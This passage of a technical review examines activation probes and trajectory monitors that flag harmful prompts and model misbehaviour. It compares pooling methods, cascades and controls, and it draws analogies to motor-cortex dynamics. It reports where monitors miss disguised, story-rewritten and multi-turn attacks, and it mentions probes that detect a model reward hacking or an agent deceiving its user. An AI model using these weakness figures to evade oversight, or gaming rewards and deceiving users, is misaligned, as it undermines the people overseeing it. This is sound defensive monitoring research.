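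The table below shows the results for some of the methods. The last column is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
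| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Rolling in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

On long attacks, the choice of pooling method mattered far more than local order. Replacing the rolling probe's 10-token means with order-free maxima changed its weighted error only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 heads instead of 10, however, the rolling means had a weighted error of 2.74%, compared with 4.50% for the maxima. The rolling means also flagged 1.0% of long harmless prompts, compared with 6.5% for the maxima, so requiring several high scores in a row can help filter out isolated spikes.

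The probes did worse on conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The rolling probe missed 26% of these. The moving average missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. The direction of change ought to be informative in such conversations, but none of the methods in the table measures it directly. The rolling probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

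A cascade can make up for some of these weaknesses. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and otherwise calls a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The study covered only prompts, so it did not test whether a probe could flag a problem partway through an answer.

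### Scoring an answer as it appears

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors answers. Anthropic built it to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer at every token.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is finished. Penalising every token equally would teach it to suspect harmless openings that happen to precede harmful text. The team therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens and weights each position's contribution to the training loss by

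weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)/τ)

where z(t) is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions i, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and three positions scoring −2, 0 and 3, the last gets about 95% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe thus learns mainly from the places that already look suspicious. In a harmless one, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

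In use, the team replaces the 16-token mean with a moving average, which makes the score depend on the order of the tokens. They chose it for convenience, because it requires storing only one number. The moving average did much worse in the Gemini tests, where Kramár and colleagues used it on far longer inputs, with a probe trained on plain means.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the system's false-positive rate can hardly have been higher than 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language-model classifier on all traffic. Testers spent about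 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability. These results are for the probe and classifier together. On its own, the probe was nearly as robust as the Haiku classifier against recorded attacks but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Developers have since used probes to detect misbehaviour by models as well as misuse by users. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model games its reward instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

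### What each readout costs

A linear probe multiplies and adds once for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and the same arithmetic gives the cost of other readouts:

| Readout | Operations | Numbers kept between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | about 8,000 in total | none |
| One layer, every token, moving average | about 8,000 per token | 1 |
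| All layers, every token, moving average | about 377,000 per token | 1 |
| All layers, every token, full score curve | about 377,000 per token | 1 for each token so far |
| Separate model with 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion per token | its own key-value cache |

Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes achieve similar accuracy to medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the compute.

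Cost is therefore a strong reason to prefer probes to text monitors, but a weak reason to prefer simple pooling to reading the trajectory of probe scores, because the scores for a million-token text are only a million numbers. Storing the raw activations at one layer for the same text would take about 4 billion. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. A monitor that has to learn from whole trajectories of long texts would face the same problem, whereas the rolling probe learned from short prompts and still worked on long ones. Adding a question after each tool call also takes more computation, because the monitored model must process the extra tokens.

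### Spending more computation on unclear cases

Some activation monitors are "dynamic" in a sense that has nothing to do with change over time. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average a prompt's activations into a single vector z, which discards the order of the tokens. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply entries of z together:

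s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The second sum covers pairs of entries, the next would cover triples, and so on up to groups of five. The classifier calculates one sum at a time and stops when the probability is far enough from 50%.

Suppose z = (1, 0.5) and the linear part gives a score of s = 1, which is a probability of 0.73. If the classifier stops only when the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8, it continues to the pair term, 4 × z₁ × z₂, which adds 2. The score is now 3 and the probability 0.95, so it stops. The team trains each group of terms with the earlier groups fixed, so every stopping point gives a usable classifier.

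The extra terms raised the F1 score only a little on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear probe | Five levels of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Gains were larger for some categories of harm, up to 10% in accuracy on certain models. Stopping early often preserved the full classifier's performance while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Adding terms did not always improve the results, and the main experiments covered harmful prompts rather than answers. On this dataset, a linear probe on averaged activations achieved most of the more complex classifier's performance.

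### Where one reading is not enough

Advocates of simple readouts must concede that the last token is often the wrong place to read. Last-token probes did much worse than pooled ones on the long reasoning that Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied, and they missed many of Doda's disguised requests. Adding a question improves the reading, but not always enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance probe or the small transformer over single-token probes, partly because of the gap on Kimi K3. Both also did consistently better at detecting when a hint had led a model to give an answer it did not believe.

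Pooling answers most of these objections without using the order of the readings. To show that order matters, a trajectory monitor therefore has to outperform a well-trained pooled monitor that reads the same tokens and learns from the same labels, not just a last-token probe or a plain mean diluted by a million tokens of code.

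## Does the order of the readings carry the signal?

A monitor that reads a sequence of activations may succeed because of their order or because of simpler features, such as their average level, and only a suitable control can show which. Motor neuroscientists have argued about the same problem in their own data for more than a decade. Churchland and colleagues found that the population state rotates during a reach, and took this as evidence that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system. Critics replied that something simpler could cause the rotation, such as neurons firing one after another in a fixed sequence.

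### Rotation as a by-product

Churchland and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. Their method, jPCA, searches for rotation and might find some in any population whose responses vary enough. To test this, they scrambled the recordings so that one neuron's response to a reach was matched with other neurons' responses to different reaches. The consistent rotation disappeared.

That control was too weak, as *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts. Jonathan Michaels and colleagues simulated neurons that were tuned to movement and peaked in a consistent sequence, but had no dynamics connecting them. The simulated activity also rotated, and Churchland's shuffles did not distinguish it from the real activity. Michaels and colleagues then designed a stricter shuffle, which kept the correlations between neurons, and concluded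 that a dynamical system still explained the recordings better.

In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham replaced shuffling with surrogate data, artificial recordings that keep chosen simple features of the real ones and are otherwise as random as possible. Their surrogates keep how activity varies together across neurons, moments and types of reach. If rotation were only a by-product of smooth responses and broad tuning, it should be about as strong in the surrogates as in the real recordings, but in the motor cortex it was stronger in the real recordings.

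But the surrogates do not preserve when each neuron peaks, and a fixed firing sequence can produce rotation without any interaction between neurons. If two neurons' firing rates follow the same sine wave a quarter of a cycle apart, a plot of one rate against the other is a circle, even if the neurons are in different animals.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, looked for such a sequence in one of Churchland's datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They sorted the neurons by when each one's average response peaked. Sorting this way creates an apparent wave even in random data, but the order taken from the average over all 108 types still held, with some jitter, for individual types.

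They then simulated 218 neurons that each produced a single bump of activity, in a fixed sequence. The height of each bump was random for each reach, and the neurons had no tuning or connections. They found clear rotations with jPCA, but none when all the neurons peaked at the same moment.

However, jPCA normally begins by subtracting each neuron's average response across all reaches, which removes any wave that is the same every time. To get rotations in the simulation with this step in place, Lebedev and colleagues had to start the wave 150 milliseconds later for half of the reaches. The real recordings showed rotations without this adjustment, so a fixed sequence does not fully explain the original result. The activity must also have differed systematically between reaches, possibly only in its timing.

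Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, asked instead whether rotation reveals where the dynamics come from. They trained an artificial network to hold a simulated arm steady against sudden pushes, using delayed feedback about the arm's position, speed and muscle activity. In one version they removed all the recurrent connections, through which neurons in a layer influence one another, so any change over time had to come from the feedback. They also analysed recordings from monkeys performing a similar task.

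| Source of the activity | Change explained by pure rotation (R²) |
|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 |
| Motion of the monkeys' joints | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Monkeys' muscle activity | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Both networks and both groups of brain areas rotated significantly more than surrogate data of the kind Elsayed and Cunningham developed. Passing that test therefore rules out some simple explanations but does not show that the recorded neurons generate the rotation. An arm that swings out and back traces a loop when its velocity is plotted against its position, and neurons that receive feedback about the arm's movement can show the same loop in their activity.

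A statistically significant effect can be weak. When the team trained a network to track a target moving at constant speed, rotation explained only 13% of the change, though this was still significantly more than in the surrogates.

Activity in the motor cortex does not rotate in every task either. Suresh and colleagues reported in 2020 that it showed little sign of rotation while monkeys grasped objects. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* compared 59 recordings and found a wave of activity in all of them, including some without rotation. It concludes that a travelling wave is sufficient but not necessary to make the path of activity for a single type of movement rotate. Whether the paths for many movements rotate together depends mostly on how much activity varies between movements compared with within each one.

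These findings don't refute the dynamical account of the motor cortex, but rotation is no longer good evidence for it. Each control ruled out only the explanations whose features it preserved, and any control for a trajectory monitor has the same limit.

### How a difference in timing becomes a component

Timing differences can also mislead principal component analysis, the method that Doda and many others use to compress activations. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, show how with a population that carries only one signal, a bump z(t). Neuron i expresses the bump with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Such shifts are common when researchers combine neurons from different sessions, because the animal's responses never start at exactly the same moment. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by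 its value and slope there, gives

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. Take a bell-shaped bump with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds before its peak, its height is 0.607 and it is rising by 0.00607 per millisecond. For a neuron that runs 20 milliseconds early, the formula gives 0.607 + 20 × 0.00607 = 0.728, close to the true value of 0.726.

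The population now appears to contain two signals, z and z′, and principal component analysis yields a component for each. The second is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. Plotted against each other, the two components trace a loop that starts and ends at the origin, although the only activity was one bump at slightly different times. In recordings from monkeys making decisions, Kobak and colleagues found second and third components that resembled the first and second derivatives of the main one, and they consider these likely artefacts.

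Smoothness alone can have a similar effect. If each of three successive readings is correlated only with its neighbours, and all the correlations are equal and positive, the first component is a hump with weights of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50, and the second falls from high to low with weights of 0.71, 0 and −0.71. With more readings, the later components are waves with progressively more cycles. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that smoothness and time shifts can each produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate.

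A developer can read every number in a transformer's activation at the same token, so shifts like those between recording sessions arise only when a classifier compares runs, not within a single run. Suppose the probe score rises whenever the model reaches an alarming passage, and the passage comes at a different position in each prompt. The curve for run i is then roughly z(t + τᵢ), and the same expansion applies, with a shift for each run instead of each neuron. The amount of the second component in a run indicates where the passage was. A classifier that uses this component appears to respond to a rising or falling signal, but it may only have learned the passage's position.

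A monitor can do well on a test set by using only the position of the request in the prompt. If the harmful requests are embedded in long stories and the harmless ones are not, the two groups differ in where the request appears. Rescaling every text to the same length doesn't remove this difference. A 20-token request at the end of a prompt fills the last 20% of a 100-token prompt but the last 2% of a 1,000-token one.

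### Sequence models that ignore the sequence

A monitor can take in readings one by one and still make no use of their order. Doda's two-state path models show how. For a prompt with activations x₁ to x_T, the likelihood summed over every route s₁ to s_T through the states is

p = Σ π(s₁) B(s₁, x₁) × A(s₁, s₂) B(s₂, x₂) × … × A(s_T−1, s_T) B(s_T, x_T)

Here π gives the probability of starting in each state, A(i, j) the probability of moving from state i to state j, and B(i, x) the likelihood of activation x in state i. Each row of A lists the probabilities of the next state, given the present one. If the rows are identical, the present state has no effect on the next, and A(i, j) can be written as q(j). The sum then separates into one factor for each token:

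p = [Σ π(j) B(j, x₁)] × [Σ q(j) B(j, x₂)] × … × [Σ q(j) B(j, x_T)]

Each token after the first now contributes a factor that doesn't depend on its position, so shuffling those tokens doesn't change the result. If π equals q, the same is true of the first token. Doda takes the logarithm and divides by T, which gives an average of single-token scores, so the model is a pooled monitor.

A three-token example shows what the transition probabilities add. Token type *a* has likelihood 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, type *b* has the reverse, and the process is equally likely to start in either state.

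| Order of tokens | Likelihood if the state persists with probability 0.8 | Likelihood if the rows are identical (0.5 throughout) |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| a, b, a | 0.058 | 0.125 |
| b, a, a | 0.096 | 0.125 |

When its states are persistent, the model assigns higher likelihood to sequences that group similar tokens together. But it assigns the same likelihood to the first and last rows, which are the reverse of each other. In the long run, a two-state process switches from state 1 to state 2 as often as it switches back, so its statistics are the same in both directions. If it also starts with its long-run probabilities, a sequence and its reverse are equally likely. A two-state model can therefore detect clusters of alarming tokens, but it can distinguish a rising path from a falling one only through its starting probabilities.

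Refitting Doda's models with identical rows would show how much of their advantage over last-token probes depends on order. If detection barely changed, the advantage would have come from reading every token.

Changes from layer to layer raise a related question. Damirchi and colleagues discard the activations and keep only the displacements, the differences between successive layers. Take a token's activations at three layers, h(0), h(1) and h(2), and a linear readout of the two displacements with weights v(0) and v(1). Multiplying out gives

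v(0) · [h(1) − h(0)] + v(1) · [h(2) − h(1)] = −v(0) · h(0) + [v(0) − v(1)] · h(1) + v(1) · h(2)

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the layers themselves. For example, if each activation is a single number, with h = (1, 3, 4) and v = (2, −1), the displacements are 2 and 1 and the score is 4 − 1 = 3. The equivalent weights on the layers are −2, 3 and −1, which give the same score: −2 + 9 − 4 = 3.

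The same rearrangement works for any number of layers, and the layer weights always add up to zero. A linear probe on all the layers can therefore compute everything a linear probe on displacements can, and more. Because the weights add up to zero, anything that is the same at every layer cancels out, which is what Damirchi and colleagues want. This includes the direct contribution of the token's original embedding. But attention layers and MLPs also add information about words to the residual stream, and that information does not cancel.

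Displacements may still help in practice, because a change of coordinates can make good weights easier to find with limited data. The derivation also doesn't cover the LSTM that Damirchi and colleagues used, which is not linear.

The shuffle test also works differently for layers. If a researcher shuffles the layers the same way for every example, a linear probe retrained on all layers performs exactly as well as before, because each weight moves with its layer. Shuffling them differently for each example would hurt the probe, but mostly because each weight would no longer apply to the same layer every time, so the drop in performance would not show that the path through the layers matters.

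### Gains from a weak baseline

Some of the static probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested ranked harmful answers below harmless ones, and a classifier retrained on data from the new setting can learn to reverse that ranking without using the shape of the curve. Their results on the Aegis dataset, for probes trained on WildGuardMix, show how much this could explain:

| Model | Static probe | Static probe, reversed if below 50% | Curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Curve classifier trained on Aegis |
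|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.7% | 69.3% | 80.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.2% | 53.8% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| Average of the other five | 76.9% | 76.9% | 81.6% | 88.8% |

The two Gemma models account for almost four-fifths of the total gain by the classifiers trained on WildGuardMix. The average gain for the other five models was 4.7 points.

Reversal cannot explain the whole gain, though. For Gemma 4 12B, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix could not have learned a reversed ranking, because the probe ranked WildGuardMix data correctly, with an AUROC of 86.2% on its test set. The classifier still reached 80.2% on Aegis, so it must have used something other than the final score. This is evidence for reading more of the curve, but the useful feature could depend little on order, such as the average score during the reasoning compared with the average during the prompt.

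The classifier trained on Aegis needs a different comparison, with a random forest trained on the same examples but given only the final score. That forest could learn to reverse the ranking or to treat middling scores as the most suspicious. The difference in performance between the two forests would measure how much the rest of the curve adds.

On two mathematics datasets, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the gain from curve features correlated with the static probe's AUROC at −0.93 and −0.89. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain is the classifier's AUROC minus the static probe's. If the classifier did equally well for every model, the correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the classifier had learned. The Aegis results come close to this case, since the classifiers trained on WildGuardMix all scored between 78.6% and 86.3%, while the static probes ranged from 30.7%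 to 87.5%.

The gain could also come from differences in length. Some of the 55 features change with the length of the text even when the curve keeps the same shape. A score that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 has a slope of about 0.006 per token over 100 tokens and 0.0006 over 1,000. A longer text is also likely to have more peaks. If harmful answers follow shorter or longer reasoning than harmless ones, a classifier could use these features as a measure of length.

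One of the team's checks makes it less likely that length is the full explanation. They stretched or compressed every curve to 512 points and trained a neural network on the result. On harmful answers, it did about as well as the hand-designed features or slightly worse. The network was not given the length directly, but it did receive a marker for the end of the prompt, which reveals the proportions of prompt and reasoning in the text.

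### Reading the steps of a diffusion model

Diffusion language models allow a cleaner comparison between monitors that use order and monitors that don't. Such a model starts with an answer entirely of blanks and fills it in over many passes rather than from left to right, blanking out some of its guesses and trying again. Every pass produces new activations for the whole text. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged these over all tokens to get one vector per pass, then trained several classifiers to recognise harmful or toxic prompts.

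The averages below cover four models. The measure is macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts.

| Classifier | Uses the order of passes | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last pass | No | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Linear probe, mean of passes | No | 84.9% | 77.6% |
| Small network, last pass | No | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| Small network, mean of passes | No | 85.8% | 85.8% |
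| Attention over passes | No | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| LSTM over passes | Yes | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Classifiers that read all the passes scored between 1.2 and 2.2 points higher on average than those that read only the last one, but reading the passes in order added nothing further. A small network given only the mean did as well as an LSTM given the whole sequence. The attention classifier also ignores order, although the paper groups it with the sequence-based methods. Its formula has no term for position, and the weight it gives a pass depends only on the activation in that pass, so shuffling the passes doesn't change its score.

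The mean was not always better than the last pass. When the team trained on WildGuardMix and tested on a third dataset, OpenAI-Moderation, the linear probe did better with the last pass in both models they tried, by 1.5 and 2.5 points. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, the LSTM beat the small network with the mean by an average of 2.6 points. The attention classifier, which ignores order, did as well as the LSTM, so the advantage seems to come from being able to give some passes more weight than others rather than from order.

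The team's own monitor outperformed all of these. A linear probe scores every pass, and the monitor counts the passes in which the score falls close to the decision threshold:

n = number of passes with |score| < τ

where τ sets how close counts as close. Liu and colleagues call these passes hesitation steps. When there are many of them, the linear probe is much more likely to be wrong, so the monitor sends the prompt to a larger probe. On average this raised macro-F1 to about 88% on WildGuardMix and 89% on ToxicChat. The count comes from a whole trajectory but doesn't depend on order, because shuffling the passes leaves n the same.

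Only the next stage uses the order of the readings. There, the larger probe reads every pass from the first hesitation step to the last, including any confident ones in between. In a test on ToxicChat with one model, giving the probe only the hesitation steps lowered macro-F1 by 0.5 points for one type of probe and 0.1 for another. The team ran this test once for each variant, so differences of this size could be chance.

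The passes did have a clear structure over time. Hesitation steps tended to come in runs, and scores near the threshold were much more likely than others to change sign at the next pass. A sequence can therefore have a clear structure over time that contributes little to classification.

The result applies most directly to tasks like this one, where the label describes the prompt and stays the same from the first pass to the last. But if an agent begins a task honestly and later starts to deceive its user, the direction of that change might be informative.

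### Controls that isolate order

Three controls would separate the effect of order from the other explanations. Each compares the trajectory monitor with a classifier trained on the same examples and labels, so neither benefits from better data.

The first is to shuffle the readings before extracting any features and then retrain. A complete shuffle of the tokens also destroys smoothness, so a drop in accuracy might mean only that the classifier relied on runs of similar scores. Two gentler versions help to locate the cause:

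| Change to each sequence | What survives | What a drop in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single tokens | The set of scores | Some form of order matters |
| Shuffle blocks of 20 tokens | The set of scores and short runs | Order over longer stretches matters |
| Reverse a random half of the sequences | All runs, long and short | Direction matters |

Reversing every sequence would not work, because a retrained classifier could simply learn the reversed pattern.

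Shuffling is a less conclusive test for raw activations than for probe scores. An activation can contain information about its position in the text, and in a diffusion model it may reflect how many blanks remain. A classifier could use this information to recover the original order, so order might still matter even if shuffling didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The second control is to match the length and format of harmful and harmless texts. For disguised requests, researchers can wrap harmless requests in the same stories and role-play as the harmful ones, so that the request appears at the same position in both. Where exact matching is impractical, they can train a classifier on length and position alone as a baseline. If that classifier reaches an AUROC of 75%, a trajectory monitor that reaches 80% on the same texts improves on it by only 5 percentage points.

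The third control is a pooled classifier refitted on the trajectory classifier's training data. For score curves, it could be the same random forest, given the mean, maximum, spread and quantiles of the single-token scores before any smoothing. Like the trajectory classifier, it could correct a reversed ranking and learn from the model's behaviour. Aegis would suit this comparison because curve features made a large difference there and the final score is a poor baseline.

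## Does a transformer have a state that evolves and prepares?

Controls can show whether order matters in a particular dataset, but not whether there was reason to expect it to. For the motor cortex, the reason came from a mechanistic theory that the neural population's state at one moment drives its state at the next, and that preparation sets the starting state. Trajectory monitors would have a similar justification if transformers worked the same way.

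| | Motor cortex | Transformer writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the past forward | Connections among the same neurons | Attention to earlier tokens, and the text itself |
| What happens to an old state | New activity replaces it | It stays in the cache unchanged |
| Outside inputs | Mostly unrecorded | The prompt and tool replies, all on record |
| Result of repeating a trial | Different spikes each time | The same activations, apart from rounding, if the tokens are the same |
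| Share of the system recorded | Perhaps a hundred neurons | Every number |

The cortex reuses one set of neurons, so a plan has to stay active, or leave some other trace in the circuit, until the movement begins. A transformer computes new vectors for each token and never alters the old ones, so it can leave a plan at the token where the plan formed and retrieve it later.

### The generation loop

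Write x(t) for the t-th token and C(t) for the key-value cache after t tokens. Each round of generation has three steps:

p(t+1) = F(C(t−1), x(t))

C(t) = C(t−1) plus the keys and values of x(t)

x(t+1) = a random draw from p(t+1)

Here p(t+1) is the set of probabilities for the next token, and F is the whole network with its weights fixed. The next token is sampled from p(t+1), which is the only random step, and then becomes the next input. This is formally a dynamical system, because the cache and the last token determine the probabilities of everything that follows, but its state grows with every token. Qasim and colleagues showed, by deleting the cache, that the software can rebuild it from the tokens, so the text so far and the weights describe the state completely. The residual stream at one token does not describe it completely, because details held only at earlier positions can still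 affect what the model writes.

The path of activations over tokens is also less like a moving population state than it appears. At any layer, attention reads the earlier tokens' vectors from the layer below. Anything the model works out at layer 20 for one token can therefore reach the next token only at layer 21 or above. It can reach lower layers only through the sampled token. So in a plot of layer-20 activations, no point directly produces the next one. Both come from lower layers and the text, and neighbouring points may be similar simply because they share nearly all their context.

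### What activations add to the text

For fixed weights, the text determines the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, relied on this when they collected activations by running a model once over finished transcripts instead of recording them during generation. Let Y be the model's later behaviour and I the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Then

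I(Y; activations) ≤ I(Y; text)

provided that the text includes any hidden reasoning. A reader with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any activation monitor.

Real monitors have limited computing power, and activations can make the same information much easier to use. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an agent deleted a file and x₂ is 1 if its report mentions a deletion. The report is wrong when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ with a single threshold can detect this, because the two wrong cases lie at diagonally opposite corners of a square and the two correct cases lie at the other two. But if one of the model's layers has already computed m = x₁x₂, then x₁ + x₂ − 2m is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a correct one, so a linear probe can detect the mismatch even though m adds no information beyond x₁ and x₂.

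*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) used a linear probe at the start of generation to predict whether a model that processes video and sound would need to reason about a request. The probe was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for predictions from text features alone and 57.7% for always guessing the more common answer. The gap between the probe and the text-based predictions overstates the benefit of reading activations, because the text features left out the video and sound.

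Activations can be recorded without measurement noise, which also removes most of the advantage that models of dynamics gave brain-machine interfaces. A Kalman filter's prediction adds less as the measurements become more reliable.

Probe scores still jump from token to token, because the words change and the probe makes errors. Averaging reduces these errors when they are independent. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in the mean of nine scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if the probe scores every token of a medical text too high, the mean will also be too high. A monitor that pools scores gets the same benefit from averaging without using the order of the tokens. Knowledge of the dynamics also helped Kao, Ryu and Shenoy's decoder compensate for neurons that the electrodes no longer reached. A developer monitoring a transformer can read more tokens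 or layers instead.

### Layers as time steps

A trajectory through the layers at one token needs a separate comparison. Computers often solve a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) in small steps of length Δ:

x(t+Δ) = x(t) + Δ f(x(t))

With f(x) = −x and Δ = 0.1, a value of 1 becomes 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. Damirchi and colleagues point out that the residual update has the same form:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ))

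The subscript on f matters because every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step. If one layer adds twice the current value and the next subtracts the current value, 1 becomes 3 and then 0. The same value can therefore move up or down depending on the layer, whereas jPCA fitted one matrix to the whole first part of a reach. The update also depends on other tokens through attention, so a token's vector alone doesn't determine its path.

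*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the change in activations from layer to layer does not fully determine what the model is computing, so its method also uses the activations themselves at selected layers.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) imitates the motor cortex studies most closely. They passed 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention layer and each MLP. This gave 64 points through the model, with 4,096 numbers at each. Most of these numbers changed gradually. The correlation between a number's values at neighbouring points was above 0.8 even in the first layers and rose in later layers. The steps between points also got longer with depth, especially in the last third of the model.

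Fernando and Guitchounts found the continuity surprising, because nothing requires an individual number in the residual stream to keep its meaning. But the residual stream copies every number forward and then adds to it. If the addition is unrelated to the number and has v times its variance, the correlation between the old and new values is

1 / √(1 + v)

The correlation exceeds 0.8 whenever v is below about 0.56. High correlations therefore show only that each update is fairly small compared with the running total.

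Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each number against its rate of change across the layers. The path turned 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. However, this kind of plot tends to turn whenever a quantity goes up and down, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A stricter control would use random artificial paths as smooth as the real ones, much as Elsayed and Cunningham did for the motor cortex.

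Fernando and Guitchounts's test for attractors is more informative. An attractor is a state or path that a system returns to after a disturbance. They replaced the model's activation at one layer with points from a grid and followed the next 12 steps. The residual stream copies a disturbance forward, so the path returns only if later layers cancel it. In the full paper, paths recovered best after a disturbance at layers 7, 15 or 23 and behaved erratically after one at layer 0. In a shorter conference version, they instead describe a pull towards the original state at layers 0 and 7 but not at later ones, and call the result preliminary.

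The grid varied only two principal components and set every other component to its average, so the test states may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Even a reliable attractor would not be a reason to prefer a trajectory monitor, because a snapshot taken after different paths converge contains what the rest of the model will use.

### What recent work on neurons changes

Neurons sit inside the MLPs and are distinct from the numbers in the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers have long thought most neurons too muddled to interpret individually. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

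Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This consistency makes it more reasonable to compare activations at different depths, though it doesn't show that the path between them matters.

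Models still use many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

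These findings concern what a monitor should read at each point, but they don't settle how it should use those readings over time. A developer could take a neuron's last value, its maximum or its path over tokens, just as with a probe score.

### Planning the end of a line

A model can predict its own later words without having planned them, because much of what follows is predictable from the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes a specific later word or concept, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to it. A model that has planned to write "accountant", for example, should first write "an" rather than "a".

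*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a case that meets both conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers traced the computation using an approximate copy of the model built from "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

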